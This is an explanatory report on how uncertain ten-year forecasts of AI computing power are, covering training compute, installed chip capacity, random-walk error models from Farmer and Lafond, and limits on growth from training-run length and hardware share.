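# Uncertainty in ten-year forecasts of computing power and AI progress

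## What is being forecast and how its growth is measured

Computing power, or compute, is one of the main inputs to artificial intelligence, along with data and the methods researchers use to train models. It is probably the easiest of these to count. AI developers have increased the amount they use several-fold every year since about 2010, and many forecasts of AI in the 2030s extend that trend. *AI in 2030*, a 2025 study that Google DeepMind commissioned from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps large public databases on AI models, chips and data centres, gives the usual reasoning. It argues that more compute has steadily produced more capable models, so a forecaster should start by extending the recent trend in compute unless there is an obvious reason it must stop. The study looked only as far as 2030, about five years ahead, which is half the span of a ten-year forecast.

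### Four quantities that forecasts confuse

Computation is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers with decimal points. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, written FLOP/s. A forecast of "AI compute" may be about either an amount of computation, in FLOP, or a speed, in FLOP/s.

Training compute is the total FLOP that a developer spends on training one model. Our World in Data reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest estimate of any model, about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Nvidia's H100 AI chip has a peak speed of 1,979 trillion low-precision operations a second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). At that speed, 100,000 H100s would need about 55 days to do the work, but chips run well below their peak speed in real training runs. Training compute for frontier models,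 the most capable of their time, has grown by a factor of about 5 a year since 2020. Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6, which reflects uncertainty about past growth due to limited data. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* still showed the same central figure in November 2026. For a wider group of notable models, Our World in Data estimates growth by a factor of 4.3 a year since 2010.

Installed capacity is the combined computing speed of all AI chips in place at a given time. It is usually measured in H100-equivalents, which count other chips in proportion to their rated speed, so one of Nvidia's newer B200 chips counts as about 2.5. By fitting a line to the H100-equivalents sold each quarter, Epoch AI estimated growth of 3.3 times a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. Epoch AI's headline describes this as growth in total capacity, but quarterly sales are additions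 to the total. The data end in late 2025 and include the rush of 2023, when the success of ChatGPT increased demand for the new H100 and quarterly additions grew about sixfold in a year. Since 2024, Epoch AI finds, quarterly additions have grown about 2.5 times a year. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

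When growth in sales slows, growth in total installed capacity slows more gradually. Suppose the industry installs 1 unit of capacity in one year, 6 in the next, and then 2.5 times the previous year's amount each year, which gives 15, 37.5 and about 94. Total capacity is then 1, 7, 22, 59.5 and 153 units. It grows sevenfold at first, then by factors of 3.1, 2.7 and 2.6, approaching the 2.5 at which installations grow. The real figures are similar. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025 while new installations grew by a factor of 2.7, and a November 2026 entry in its *Data Insights* puts a year's growth in compute capacity at a factor of 2.6. For a forecast that starts now, an annual growth factor of about 2.5 is a better starting point than 3.3.

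Inference capacity is the amount of work that chips can do when people use finished models. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for running agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks in many steps, grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year, while raw arithmetic speed grew by a factor of 2.6. The two rates differ because running a model requires moving data in and out of memory and between chips as well as doing arithmetic, and the index used to measure capacity scores hardware on both. Epoch AI's *AI chips* describes this index.

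Running capacity can't be given as a single figure, as chip sales can, because it depends on the model being run, the length of requests and the minimum speed of reply. To estimate how much the world's newer Nvidia chips could serve, Epoch AI chose the open model Kimi K2.6, requests of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and a minimum reply speed. The 4.6 also comes from a single year's comparison, which is a weak basis for a ten-year projection.

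Effective compute is training compute adjusted upward for better algorithms. If a training run uses 10²⁶ FLOP to achieve what an earlier year's methods would have needed 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP to achieve, its effective compute is 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP relative to that year. Effective compute grows faster than training compute as long as algorithms improve. Researchers can't count it directly, and their estimates depend on the base year and the task they use for comparison.

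These quantities also limit one another. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a single frontier training run occupied about 2.5% of installed capacity while it ran. If training compute grows by a factor of 5 each year and installed capacity by a factor of 2.5, that share doubles annually and passes 100% in the sixth year. Developers can delay this by training for longer, but each doubling of a run's length adds only one year. The two trends therefore cannot both continue unchanged for ten years, which is easy to miss when they are charted separately.

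### Doubling times and logarithmic axes

A growth rate can be stated as an annual multiple, as orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year, or as a doubling time. A quantity that multiplies by 2.5 each year gains about 0.40 orders of magnitude a year, because the base-10 logarithm of 2.5 is 0.398. A doubling is 0.301 orders of magnitude, so the doubling time is 0.301 divided by 0.398, or 0.76 years, which is about nine months. Over ten years, the quantity grows by 3.98 orders of magnitude, a factor of roughly 9,500.

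| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Factor if the rate held for ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months | 9.8 million |
| Chip capacity sold per quarter, since 2022 | 3.3× | 7 months | 150,000 |
| Chip capacity sold per quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months | 9,500 |
| Capacity for running agents, one year only | 4.6× | 5.5 months | 4.2 million |

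The last column shows how compounding enlarges differences that look small in the second column. It is not a forecast. The two rates for chip sales end up sixteenfold apart, and a writer who uses the growth rate of training compute for new chip capacity will be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

Charts of these trends nearly always use a logarithmic vertical axis, on which each equal step upward multiplies the quantity by ten instead of adding a fixed amount. Training compute at the frontier has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020, by Epoch AI's count, so on an ordinary chart one metre tall the 2020 models would sit a tenth of a millimetre above the bottom. On a logarithmic axis, steady exponential growth becomes a straight line. Its slope is the growth rate, which is 0.7 orders of magnitude a year for training compute and 0.4 for new chip capacity. Exponential growth is the natural first guess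 because, as Epoch AI notes, it arises whenever growth is proportional to the current amount, as when investment pays for further investment.

On a logarithmic axis, a lasting change in the growth rate appears as a bend in the line. When quarterly chip sales went from growing sixfold a year to growing 2.5 times, the line kept rising, but its slope fell by about half. A logarithmic axis also makes errors look small. A figure that is wrong by a factor of two is off by less than a third of the distance between one power of ten and the next, so readers can easily mistake imprecise data for precise data.

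### Why measured compute is itself an estimate

Companies publish few training compute figures, so outsiders have to estimate most of them. Our World in Data reports that about half of the 1,102 models in the notable group have no training compute figure, and that many of these are the newest leading models. The seven highest estimates are all for models from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. None of these models is from Anthropic, although its Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities in November 2026 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Anthropic may train with less compute, or outsiders may know too little to estimate how much it uses.

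Gaps like this can distort the trend as well as the list. xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, once had the highest estimate, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP according to Epoch AI. The estimate for GPT-6 Astra, fourteen months later, is less than twice that, whereas growth of 5 times a year would have produced more than a sixfold rise. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the shortfall is large enough to notice. Either the largest runs are no longer growing as quickly, or larger ones exist among the models without an estimate. The public data are not enough to determine which.

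Chip counts have a similar problem. Epoch AI infers sales from revenue, other financial disclosures and analysts' reports. Its estimate for Nvidia is fairly precise, at about 791,000 H100 and H200 chips in the third quarter of 2024, with a range of 676,000 to 930,000. For one type of Google chip in early 2023, the top of the range is more than three times the bottom, and Epoch AI warns against taking its intervals for Huawei "too literally". These figures count chips sold, some of which are not switched on for months. Counting supercomputers directly is harder still. The dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers only 10–20% of existing capacity, though it shows the performance of leading systems doubling every nine months, the same pace as recent chip sales.

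OpenAI is the best-documented developer and, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the only leading laboratory to have disclosed its own capacity over time. It disclosed this capacity as electrical power, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. To convert gigawatts into computing speed, Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's new chips matched the mix Nvidia was selling, after a delay of up to two quarters. It also allows for rounding and for a one-in-ten chance that the power figures include cooling and other overheads. It estimates that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

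A second method divides OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing by rental prices. For the end of 2025 it gives 1.64 million, close to the power method's estimate. For the end of 2024 it gives 506,000, while the power method gives 384,000. The ranges overlap, so neither result rules out the other, but the two methods imply quite different growth rates, even though OpenAI discloses more than any other company. OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 4.5 times in 2025 according to the power method and about 3.2 times according to the spending method. If those rates continued for ten years, the resulting estimates would differ by a factor of nearly thirty.

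The evidence for OpenAI's rivals is weaker. The estimate for Anthropic relies on a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors, which put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts. Epoch AI's range for Google DeepMind is wide, from 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, mainly because nobody outside Google knows how the company divides its chips among DeepMind, cloud customers and its other businesses.

Errors of this kind harm a forecast only if they change over time. If every estimate were 20% too low, the line on a logarithmic chart would sit a little lower, but its slope would stay the same. If leading developers disclose less each year, however, the largest runs drop out of the data and growth appears to slow, whether or not it has.

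### Two meanings of "harder to predict"

People who say that AI is becoming less predictable may mean one of two things. The first is that error rises with the forecast horizon, the time between making a forecast and the date it is about. A forecast for 2036 will usually miss by more than a forecast for 2028. This was also true in 2016, and it would remain true even if AI progress were steady, because nobody knows the growth rate exactly. If training compute grows 4-fold a year, it rises about a million-fold in ten years, and if it grows 6-fold a year, it rises about 60 million-fold. After two years, the higher figure would be only 2.25 times the lower one.

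The other claim is that a ten-year forecast made today is less reliable than one made a decade ago. The horizon is the same in both cases, so any difference must come from a change in the world or in what forecasters know about it. A direct test would compare the errors of ten-year forecasts made at different times, but nobody can score one made in 2026 until 2036, so until then the claim has to rest on argument.

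Forecasters now have detailed chip data going back to 2022 and a much longer run of training figures, and training compute has grown about 4 to 5 times a year for well over a decade. But AI has begun to speed up AI research, and if that speed-up feeds on itself, the past growth rate will be a worse guide than it was in 2016, when people did nearly all the research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) discusses an investigation of Anthropic by METR, a research organisation where Cotra works. Anthropic had said that it might soon reach a threshold at which AI capabilities improve twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Cotra reads the investigation as showing that the company has already crossed it. If the acceleration compounds, Cotra writes, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

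This is more relevant to capability and effective compute than to the number of chips, since Anthropic's definition excludes acceleration that comes from having more compute. Physical capacity still depends on construction. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so a forecaster can learn a good deal about 2028 from sites already under construction, but there are no such sites for 2036.

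## Why forecast error grows with the horizon

There are no construction sites to count yet for 2036, so a forecast for that year has to extend past growth. Its likely error depends on how many years of data the forecaster has and on what happens after an unusual year. Suppose companies buy twice as many AI chips in one year as anyone expected. They might cut back the next year, returning sales to the old path, or they might keep growing from the higher level. Statisticians have a standard model for each case, and the two models give very different ranges for ten years ahead. Ten or twenty years of data are often not enough to tell which model a technology follows.

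### Two models of the same trend

Both models use y(t), the natural logarithm of the quantity in year t. Let μ be the average yearly increase in y(t). For a quantity that grows by a factor of 4.5 each year, roughly the pace of training compute since 2010, μ is about 1.5.

The simpler model is a fixed line plus noise:

y(t) = y(0) + μt + e(t)

The logarithm in year t equals its starting value, plus t years of average growth, plus a deviation e(t) that affects only that year and is independent of the deviations in other years. Anyone who draws a straight line through the points on a logarithmic chart and treats the scatter around it as random is using this model.

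A random walk with drift starts from last year's value instead:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here this year's logarithm equals last year's, plus average growth (the drift), plus a new shock n(t). Applying the rule year after year from the start gives

y(t) = y(0) + μt + n(1) + n(2) + … + n(t)

The random walk differs from the fixed line only in its noise. Its noise is the sum of every shock so far, none of which fades, rather than a single deviation.

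For example, suppose a quantity starts at 1 and is expected to quadruple each year, reaching 4, 16, 64 and then 256. In the second year, a one-off shock doubles it from 16 to 32. If the quantity follows a fixed trend line, it returns to 64 in the third year and reaches 256 in the fourth. If it follows a random walk, it grows to 128 and then 512, and stays at twice the original path until another shock moves it.

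Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, argued that the random walk describes most technologies better. They studied the costs of dozens of products, from transistors to milk. Most of the records were too short for the usual statistical tests to distinguish the two models, so they compared the accuracy of the models' forecasts. The random walk forecasts were more accurate on average, especially over short horizons.

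### How the error builds up

Suppose a forecaster has m yearly changes to work with, which takes m + 1 years of data. The natural estimate of μ, written μ̂, is the average of those changes. Adding them up cancels every value except the first and the last, which leaves

μ̂ = (y(t) − y(t−m)) / m

If the trend in compute is a random walk, the estimate of its growth rate depends only on the two end points and the number of years between them. Public databases hold compute estimates for hundreds of AI models, but fifteen years of these estimates would measure the growth rate no better than one reliable figure at each end.

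The forecast for τ years ahead starts from the latest value and adds τ years of estimated growth:

forecast = y(t) + μ̂τ

The actual outcome consists of τ years of true average growth and τ new shocks:

outcome = y(t) + μτ + n(t+1) + … + n(t+τ)

Subtracting the forecast from the outcome gives the error:

error = τ(μ − μ̂) + n(t+1) + … + n(t+τ)

The slope term, τ(μ − μ̂), is the error in the estimated growth rate multiplied by the forecast horizon in years. The shock term is the rest of the forecast error, which comes from unexpected events during those years.

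To find the typical size of the error, assume that the shocks are independent of one another and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation K, the yearly volatility. The variances of independent quantities add up. The shock term is a sum of τ shocks with variance K² each, so its variance is K²τ. The estimate μ̂ is an average of m changes, so its variance is K²/m. Multiplying a quantity by τ multiplies its variance by τ², which makes the variance of the slope term K²τ²/m. The slope estimate depends only on past shocks and the shock term only on future ones, so these two are independent as well, and the variance of the whole error is

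K²(τ + τ²/m)

Farmer and Lafond credit a more general form of this result to Sampson (1991). They extend it to the realistic case where the forecaster must also estimate K from the same m changes. The error divided by its estimated size then follows Student's t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, which has wider tails than the normal distribution. The tails are much wider with five yearly changes and modestly wider with fifteen.

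The slope term, K²τ²/m, is τ/m times the shock term, K²τ, so it is smaller while the horizon τ is shorter than the record m and larger once τ exceeds m. Future shocks partly cancel because good years offset bad ones, so their total typically grows with the square root of time. But a mistake in the growth rate pushes the forecast in the same direction every year, so its effect grows in proportion to the horizon.

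For a ten-year forecast from about fifteen years of training-compute data, τ/m is two-thirds. Uncertainty about the slope then accounts for 40% of the variance, and future shocks account for 60%. A shorter record makes the slope less certain, though many forecasters prefer recent data because the industry of 2012 was so different from today's. The period since 2020 provides about six yearly changes, which raises the slope's share of the variance above 60%. The chip sales data begin in 2022 and provide at most four changes, which raises it above 70%.

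### A worked example

This example uses K = 0.5 and m = 15. The value of K is an illustration, not an estimate for AI. With this K, a typical shock multiplies or divides the quantity by about 1.65, so a quantity that normally grows by a factor of 4.5 a year might grow by a factor of 7.4 in a good year and 2.7 in a bad one.

At a horizon of ten years, τ + τ²/m is 10 + 100/15, or 16.7. Multiplying its square root, 4.08, by K gives 2.04. A Student t variable with 14 degrees of freedom falls within 2.145 of zero 95% of the time, so the 95% prediction interval (a range meant to contain the future value with 95% probability) extends 2.04 × 2.145 = 4.38 natural log units on either side of the forecast. This is a factor of e^4.38, or about 80, in either direction. At two years, the same calculation gives a factor of about 5.

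| Horizon | Slope's share of variance (random walk) | 95% interval, random walk | 95% interval, fixed line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6% | factor of 3 either way | factor of 2.4 either way |
| 2 years | 12% | 5 | 2.4 |
| 5 years | 25% | 16 | 2.5 |
| 10 years | 40% | 80 | 2.9 |
| 20 years | 57% | 1,500 | 4 |

The fixed-line column uses the standard formula for predicting from a fitted line, with deviations sized so that yearly changes are exactly as variable as in the random walk. At one year the two models hardly differ. At ten years the fixed line gives a range about 8-fold wide, and the random walk gives one more than 6,000-fold wide. A large part of the gap arises because shocks accumulate in the random walk but fade in the fixed-line model. The rest comes from uncertainty about the slope. When the data scatter around a fixed line, all sixteen points help to locate it, and the growth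 rate has a standard error of only 0.02, compared with 0.13 in the random walk. Someone who fits a line to data that actually follow a random walk will therefore think the growth rate is much better known than it is.

A ten-year forecast that is uncertain by a factor of 80 either way can still be useful for estimating the average pace of growth. Growth of 4.5 times a year comes to a factor of 3.4 million in ten years, with an interval from about 43,000 to 270 million. Even the bottom of that range is an enormous increase. Expressed as average growth, the interval runs from 2.9 to 7 times a year. The equivalent range over two years is wider, from 2 to 10 times a year, because one or two unusual years can dominate a short average. A longer horizon therefore reduces uncertainty about the average growth rate but increases uncertainty about the final amount of computation.

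More data would help only up to a point. With thirty yearly changes instead of fifteen, the ten-year factor falls from 80 to about 42, and with six it rises to about 760. With perfect knowledge of μ and K, it would still be 22 because the future shocks remain.

The volatility, K, has an even larger effect because it is in the exponent. Halving K to 0.25 takes the square root of the factor, reducing it from 80 to about 9, while doubling K to 1 squares the factor, raising it to about 6,400. Readers therefore need to know the value of K to interpret a ten-year interval of this kind.

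The central forecast in these calculations is a median, so the outcome is equally likely to be above or below it. The mean is much higher because the upper half of the range extends so far. If K were known to be exactly 0.5, the ten-year mean would be eight times the median. Two forecasters who agreed on every probability could therefore report central forecasts that differ by a factor of eight, if one gave the median and the other the mean.

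### Testing the formula on past technologies

Real technologies need not behave like random walks, so Farmer and Lafond ran hindcasts, which forecast a past period using only the data available before it. They started with cost records for 66 technologies in chemicals, energy, computer hardware, consumer goods, food and DNA sequencing, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen at a statistically significant rate. For each technology and every possible starting year, they estimated the trend and volatility from the previous five yearly changes, then forecast the cost in every later year on record, up to twenty years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts. They chose such a short window because many of the records are only ten or twenty years long, and a longer window would have left fewer forecasts to check.

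Yearly volatility was 0.02 for milk and 0.83 for DNA sequencing, so a forecast error that would be huge for milk would be trivial for sequencing. To compare errors across technologies, Farmer and Lafond divided each error by the technology's estimated volatility and by the amount the formula predicts for its horizon. If the formula holds, the rescaled errors from all 53 technologies and twenty horizons should fall on a single curve, the Student t distribution.

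The errors grew with the horizon in the way the formula predicts, but their squares were about twice as large as they should have been. The reason was autocorrelation: a shock in one year tended to continue into the next. Farmer and Lafond allowed for this by changing the yearly rule to

y(t) − y(t−1) = μ + v(t) + θv(t−1)

where v(t) is the new shock and θ is the fraction of it that recurs a year later. With θ = 0.63, a shock that moves the logarithm by 0.10 at first moves it by another 0.063 in the following year, and the whole 0.163 is permanent. Using this one value for every technology, they matched the average size of the errors closely from three to twenty years ahead, and predicted slightly too little error at one and two years. The pooled errors also fell close to the single curve, with gaps no larger than chance would be expected to produce.

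That is a good result for such a simple model, although they chose the autocorrelation of 0.63 because it fitted the errors. When they averaged the autocorrelations measured in each technology's own record, they got 0.25, and the predicted distribution failed their tests. They could not settle whether the model was correctly specified. Some of the autocorrelation may also come from the data, since many of the figures are yearly averages, and averaging a random walk makes neighbouring changes correlated even when the underlying shocks are independent.

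The correction is large for a ten-year forecast. Applying θ = 0.63 to the worked example raises the two-year factor from 5 to about 7 and the ten-year factor from 80 to roughly 350.

Farmer and Lafond also lengthened the fitting window from 4 yearly changes to 16, and the errors fell about as much as the formula predicts. If growth rates had shifted often, the older data should have made the forecasts worse. Some records did contain clear trend breaks, and the hindcast results include the errors those breaks caused, so the breaks were neither large nor common enough to make the method fail. Beyond about eleven years, there was some evidence that progress was slower than forecast, but few records are long enough to test that.

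Farmer and Lafond used each technology's complete record, including the years that the hindcasts treated as unknown, to decide whether it was improving. They left out 13 technologies, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A forecaster in 1975 would not have known to leave it out. The hindcasts therefore measure only how well the method works for technologies that kept improving. This weakens the test as a guide to AI, because nobody can be sure in advance that a technology will keep improving.

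Their forecast for solar panels applies the full method to 33 yearly changes, with an average fall in the logarithm of cost of 0.10 a year and a volatility of 0.15. From 2013 to 2030 the expected fall was 17 × 0.10 = 1.7, and the corrected formula gives a standard deviation of about 1.03. The cost in 2030 would be no lower than in 2013 only if the forecast missed by at least 1.65 standard deviations, which has a probability of about 5%. Solar panels had less than a third of the 0.5 volatility in the worked example and twice as many years of data, so a forecast seventeen years ahead could still support a fairly firm conclusion.

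### Faster improvement came with more volatility

Farmer and Lafond found that the technologies that improved fastest also improved least steadily. A straight-line fit gives K = 0.02 + 0.76r, where K measures how unsteady the improvement is and r is the yearly fall in the logarithm of cost. The fit accounts for 87% of the variation in K among the technologies.

| Technology | Yearly fall in log cost | Yearly volatility K |
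|---|---|---|
| Milk (US) | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Solar panels | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Memory chips (DRAM) | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Transistors | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Hard disks | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| DNA sequencing | 0.84 | 0.83 |

They knew of no reason to expect faster-improving technologies to fluctuate more. They suggest that investment in technology may involve a trade-off between risk and return, as in finance, or that fast improvement may amplify fluctuations. Transistors are a partial exception because they improved faster than memory chips and more steadily, so a technology can improve quickly and still follow a fairly reliable trend.

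Training compute grows faster than anything in the sample, so if the pattern extends to AI, its computing trends should be among the most volatile. DNA sequencing, the fastest technology in the sample, improved by a factor of about 2.3 a year, while training compute has grown by a factor of 4 to 5. Even new chip capacity, at about 2.5, is slightly outside the range. Farmer and Lafond also fitted a curve, K = 0.51 × r^0.72, to the same data, and it diverges from the straight line at high speeds. For growth of 4.5 times a year, the straight line gives K = 1.16 and the curve gives 0.68. With fifteen yearly changes, the corresponding ten-year factors are about 26,000 and just under 400. Both fits are reasonable, but the sample has no data at that speed to support either, so it can't supply a value of K for training compute.

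### Applying the method to AI computing

The cost records have a more basic difference from the AI data. A unit cost says how much a dollar buys. Training compute also depends on how many dollars a developer decides to spend:

training compute = spending × FLOP per dollar

The logarithm of training compute is the sum of the logarithms of spending and FLOP per dollar, so its volatility depends on the volatility of each and on whether they move together. If both had a yearly volatility of 0.3 and were independent, the volatility of training compute would be 0.42. If they always rose and fell together, it would be 0.6. If a rush of spending pushed up the price of chips, the two would partly offset each other and the volatility would be below 0.42. The hindcasts include transistors and memory chips, so they provide evidence about FLOP per dollar, but not about the spending plans of a few large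 companies.

Farmer and Lafond were wary of using the method to forecast quantities. In an appendix on solar energy, they say that production seems more likely than cost to depart systematically from exponential growth. The growth rate of wind power changed sharply around 1988, and a forecast of nuclear power based on its growth up to 1980 would have been far too optimistic. Solar had grown 42.5% a year for thirty years, and they calculated that it would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027 if that growth continued. They gave no error range for this figure because they had not yet worked out how to make a reliable one for production.

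Wright's law, proposed in 1936, links a product's cost to the total number ever made, whereas Moore's law in its general form links cost to time. Farmer and Lafond report that Nagy and colleagues (2013) compared these and other rules on nearly the same data and found the two roughly tied for first place, although that comparison assumed a fixed line plus noise. A tie is expected while production grows exponentially, because cumulative production then also grows exponentially with time and the two rules give the same answer. When production slows, the two rules give different forecasts. Under Wright's law, a slowdown in chip production would also slow the fall in the cost of computation, so training compute would lose growth from both parts of the equation. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) developed a method for making probability forecasts from Wright's law in *How well do experience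 curves predict technological progress?*

Measurement error has the opposite effect. A mistake in one model's estimated training compute does not carry over to the next model, so this part of the scatter behaves like noise around a fixed line. A forecaster who calculates K from the published estimates will count some of these mistakes as lasting shocks and get an interval that is too wide.

Some evidence also suggests that installed capacity grows more smoothly than K = 0.5 implies. Epoch AI has estimated its yearly growth at 3 times and 2.6 times, and the logarithms of these estimates differ by only 0.14. Chips stay in use for years, so one unusual quarter has little effect on the total. Two growth rates are far too few to estimate volatility, though, and a smooth series may still have an unstable growth rate. The random walk with drift assumes that μ is constant and that shocks affect only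 the level, so it cannot represent a lasting slowdown like the one in chip sales after 2023.

If the growth rate μ itself changes, errors can grow much faster. Suppose it receives a small permanent shock each year. In a ten-year forecast, a shock in the first year affects all ten years of growth, one in the second year affects nine, and so on. The variance from these shocks increases roughly with the cube of the horizon, so doubling the horizon multiplies it by about eight. Farmer and Lafond note that processes in which squared errors grow faster than τ² are easy to construct. They saw no sign of such growth in the 53 technologies they studied, but none of those was a technology that might speed up its own development, as AI may now be doing.

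These differences make the formula more useful for its structure than for any particular number. The error in any extrapolated trend can be divided into a wrong slope and later shocks, but the factor of 80 applies only to a quantity with that volatility, that much data and a constant average growth rate.

Farmer and Lafond offered their method as a benchmark for testing better ones, and thought that using data on production, patents and research spending should improve the forecasts. *Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025) reviews a decade of the Oxford group's work on models of this type and sets out an agenda for further research. The review is not independent, since Lafond co-invented the method. The group has also begun to turn towards AI, and a new forecasting programme at INET Oxford, the university's Institute for New Economic Thinking, covers the spread and performance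 of AI alongside the energy transition.

Many technologies spread along an S-curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they approach a ceiling. Glavackij, Percia David and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond S-curves*, compared S-curve forecasts with those of a simple ARIMA model, a type of time-series model that includes the random walk with drift. They found mostly similar errors and concluded that the simple model was preferable. Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, got better results from a more flexible S-curve, which they tested on 120 mature technologies from canals to mobile phones. It outperformed popular alternatives, and its central forecasts were typically within a factor of two of the outcome, even when made decades ahead with the technology only 5% of the way through its spread. Their 90% interval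 for solar output in 2050 runs from 18 to 290 petawatt-hours a year. This sixteenfold range is far narrower than the ten-year range in the worked example, although the horizon is more than twenty years.

A ceiling helps keep the interval narrow, because growth has to slow as the technology approaches it. The 120 technologies had all matured before the test, so their ceilings were visible in the data. AI computing has not levelled off, and nobody knows whether today's installed capacity is 50% of its eventual level or a small fraction of 1%.

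## What could make computing growth speed up or slow down

The random walk in the previous section includes good and bad years, but its average growth rate never changes. A trend break is a lasting change in that rate, and over ten years it can matter more than any single bad year. If training compute grew 5-fold a year for three years and then 2.5-fold a year for seven, it would end up at 1/128 of what steady 5-fold growth would give. That outcome would fall outside the interval in the worked example, which spans a factor of 80 either way.

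A band fitted to past data leaves out kinds of break that are absent from the data. If no war closed the chip factories and no treaty capped the size of training runs during the period covered, neither event affects the estimated volatility K, however likely either has since become.

Years without a break in the trend are also only weak evidence that none is coming. If the chance of a break were 5% each year, fifteen years would pass without one 46% of the time, and the chance of at least one in the next ten years would be 40%. If the chance were 18% each year, fifteen years would still pass without a break about 5% of the time, and the chance of one in the next ten years would be about 86%. Fifteen years of data without a break therefore can't show a forecaster whether one in the next decade is unlikely or very likely.

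Whether the AI record is free of breaks depends partly on which models count as frontier models. In an early paper, Epoch AI found slower growth among large models from 2016 to 2022, and Lohn (2023) used Epoch AI's data to argue that growth at the frontier had slowed after about 2017. Epoch AI later changed its definition of a frontier model, and measured growth was noticeably faster under the new one. The past growth rate alone isn't enough to tell how long the trend can last, so it helps to look at what has produced it.

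### What the growth consists of

The compute of a training run is the product of three quantities:

training compute = installed capacity × share of capacity used × length of the run

Installed capacity depends in turn on how much companies spend on chips and how much speed each dollar buys, which is the chips' price-performance. While growth is steady, the yearly growth factors multiply:

growth in training compute = growth in spending × growth in price-performance × growth in run length × growth in share

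Capital spending by the largest cloud companies has grown about 70% a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that price-performance has improved 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Together, these rates imply that the computing power bought each year grows about 2.5-fold (1.7 × 1.49), which matches the recent growth in chip sales. Epoch AI also finds that training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. If training compute grows 5-fold a year, the remaining factor of about 1.4 would come from growth in the share of computing power used for each run.

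| Part of the growth | Factor per year | Factor over ten years | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on chips and data centres | 1.7 | 200 | The size of the economy |
| Price-performance of chips | 1.49 | 54 | The physics of chips, far off but not infinitely so |
| Length of a training run | 1.4 | 29 | About a year |
| Share of capacity given to one run | 1.4 | 29 | 100%, and in practice much less |

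The length of training runs and the share of computing capacity devoted to a single run together account for about 40% of the growth in training compute, measured on a logarithmic scale. Neither can keep growing at its recent pace for another ten years. At that pace, a 100-day run would lengthen to nearly eight years. If both stopped growing, training compute could grow only as fast as capacity, which now grows about 2.5-fold a year.

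Price-performance has more room to improve. In its 2025 study, Epoch AI cited a theoretical analysis that allows for at least a 50-fold improvement in AI hardware, which would take about ten years at 49% a year. But progress is uneven. Epoch AI found that price-performance rose only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips replaced older ones. A forecast based on either period alone would have been badly wrong about the other.

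### Longer runs and a larger share of the world's chips

A developer that trains a model for too long risks being overtaken by a rival that starts later with better chips and algorithms. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* treats one year as the practical maximum for a training run. For each frontier language model since 2020 with enough available data, Epoch AI calculated how much compute the same hardware would have supplied in a full year. That figure grew 3.2-fold a year, while actual training compute grew 4.8-fold. The gap therefore shrinks by a factor of 4.8/3.2, or 1.5, each year. If both trends continue, training compute will reach the one-year limit around March 2029.

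After that, growth would drop from 4.8-fold to 3.2-fold a year unless developers added hardware faster. If it did, a forecast that extended the 4.8-fold rate from late 2026 to late 2036 would be too high by a factor of about 23.

The date when training runs will stop getting longer is very uncertain. Epoch AI's analysis gives a 90% interval of February 2028 to November 2030, but its summary gives one of 2026 to 2036. Only 19 of the 42 models in the analysis have an estimate of training time. If developers tolerated three-year runs, the trend would reach that limit in 2031. Epoch AI has also argued that runs longer than about nine months make poor economic sense, and the trend would reach that length around 2027. Growth in run length may also slow gradually. In its work on electricity demand, Epoch AI expected run length to grow only 10–20% a year through 2030.

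Once runs stop getting longer, developers can keep up 5-fold growth only by using more hardware. In 2025 a frontier run occupied about 2.5% of installed capacity, so its share can grow 40-fold before it reaches 100%. If capacity grows by a factor of g each year, the time left is

years = ln 40 / ln(5/g)

This gives about nine years if g = 3.3, Epoch AI's estimate of the yearly growth in total capacity since 2022, and a little over five if g = 2.5, the slower rate used earlier. Even at the faster rate, the present trend in training compute could not last the whole decade.

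A limit of 100% is also far too high, because no company will get every AI chip in the world. In a 2024 study of the limits to scaling, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training run could use about 26% of the world's chips, with a range of 16% to 40%. With a limit of 26%, the nine years shrink to less than six, and the five years to three and a half.

While runs are still getting longer, these dates move back because the hardware in each run needs to grow only about 3.2-fold a year. A lower figure would push them back further. Epoch AI also gives an estimate of 2.4, at which the share would not rise at all, but a forum essay, *Slowdown After 2028*, gets 3.55 by comparing GPT-4's chips with a site due in 2026.

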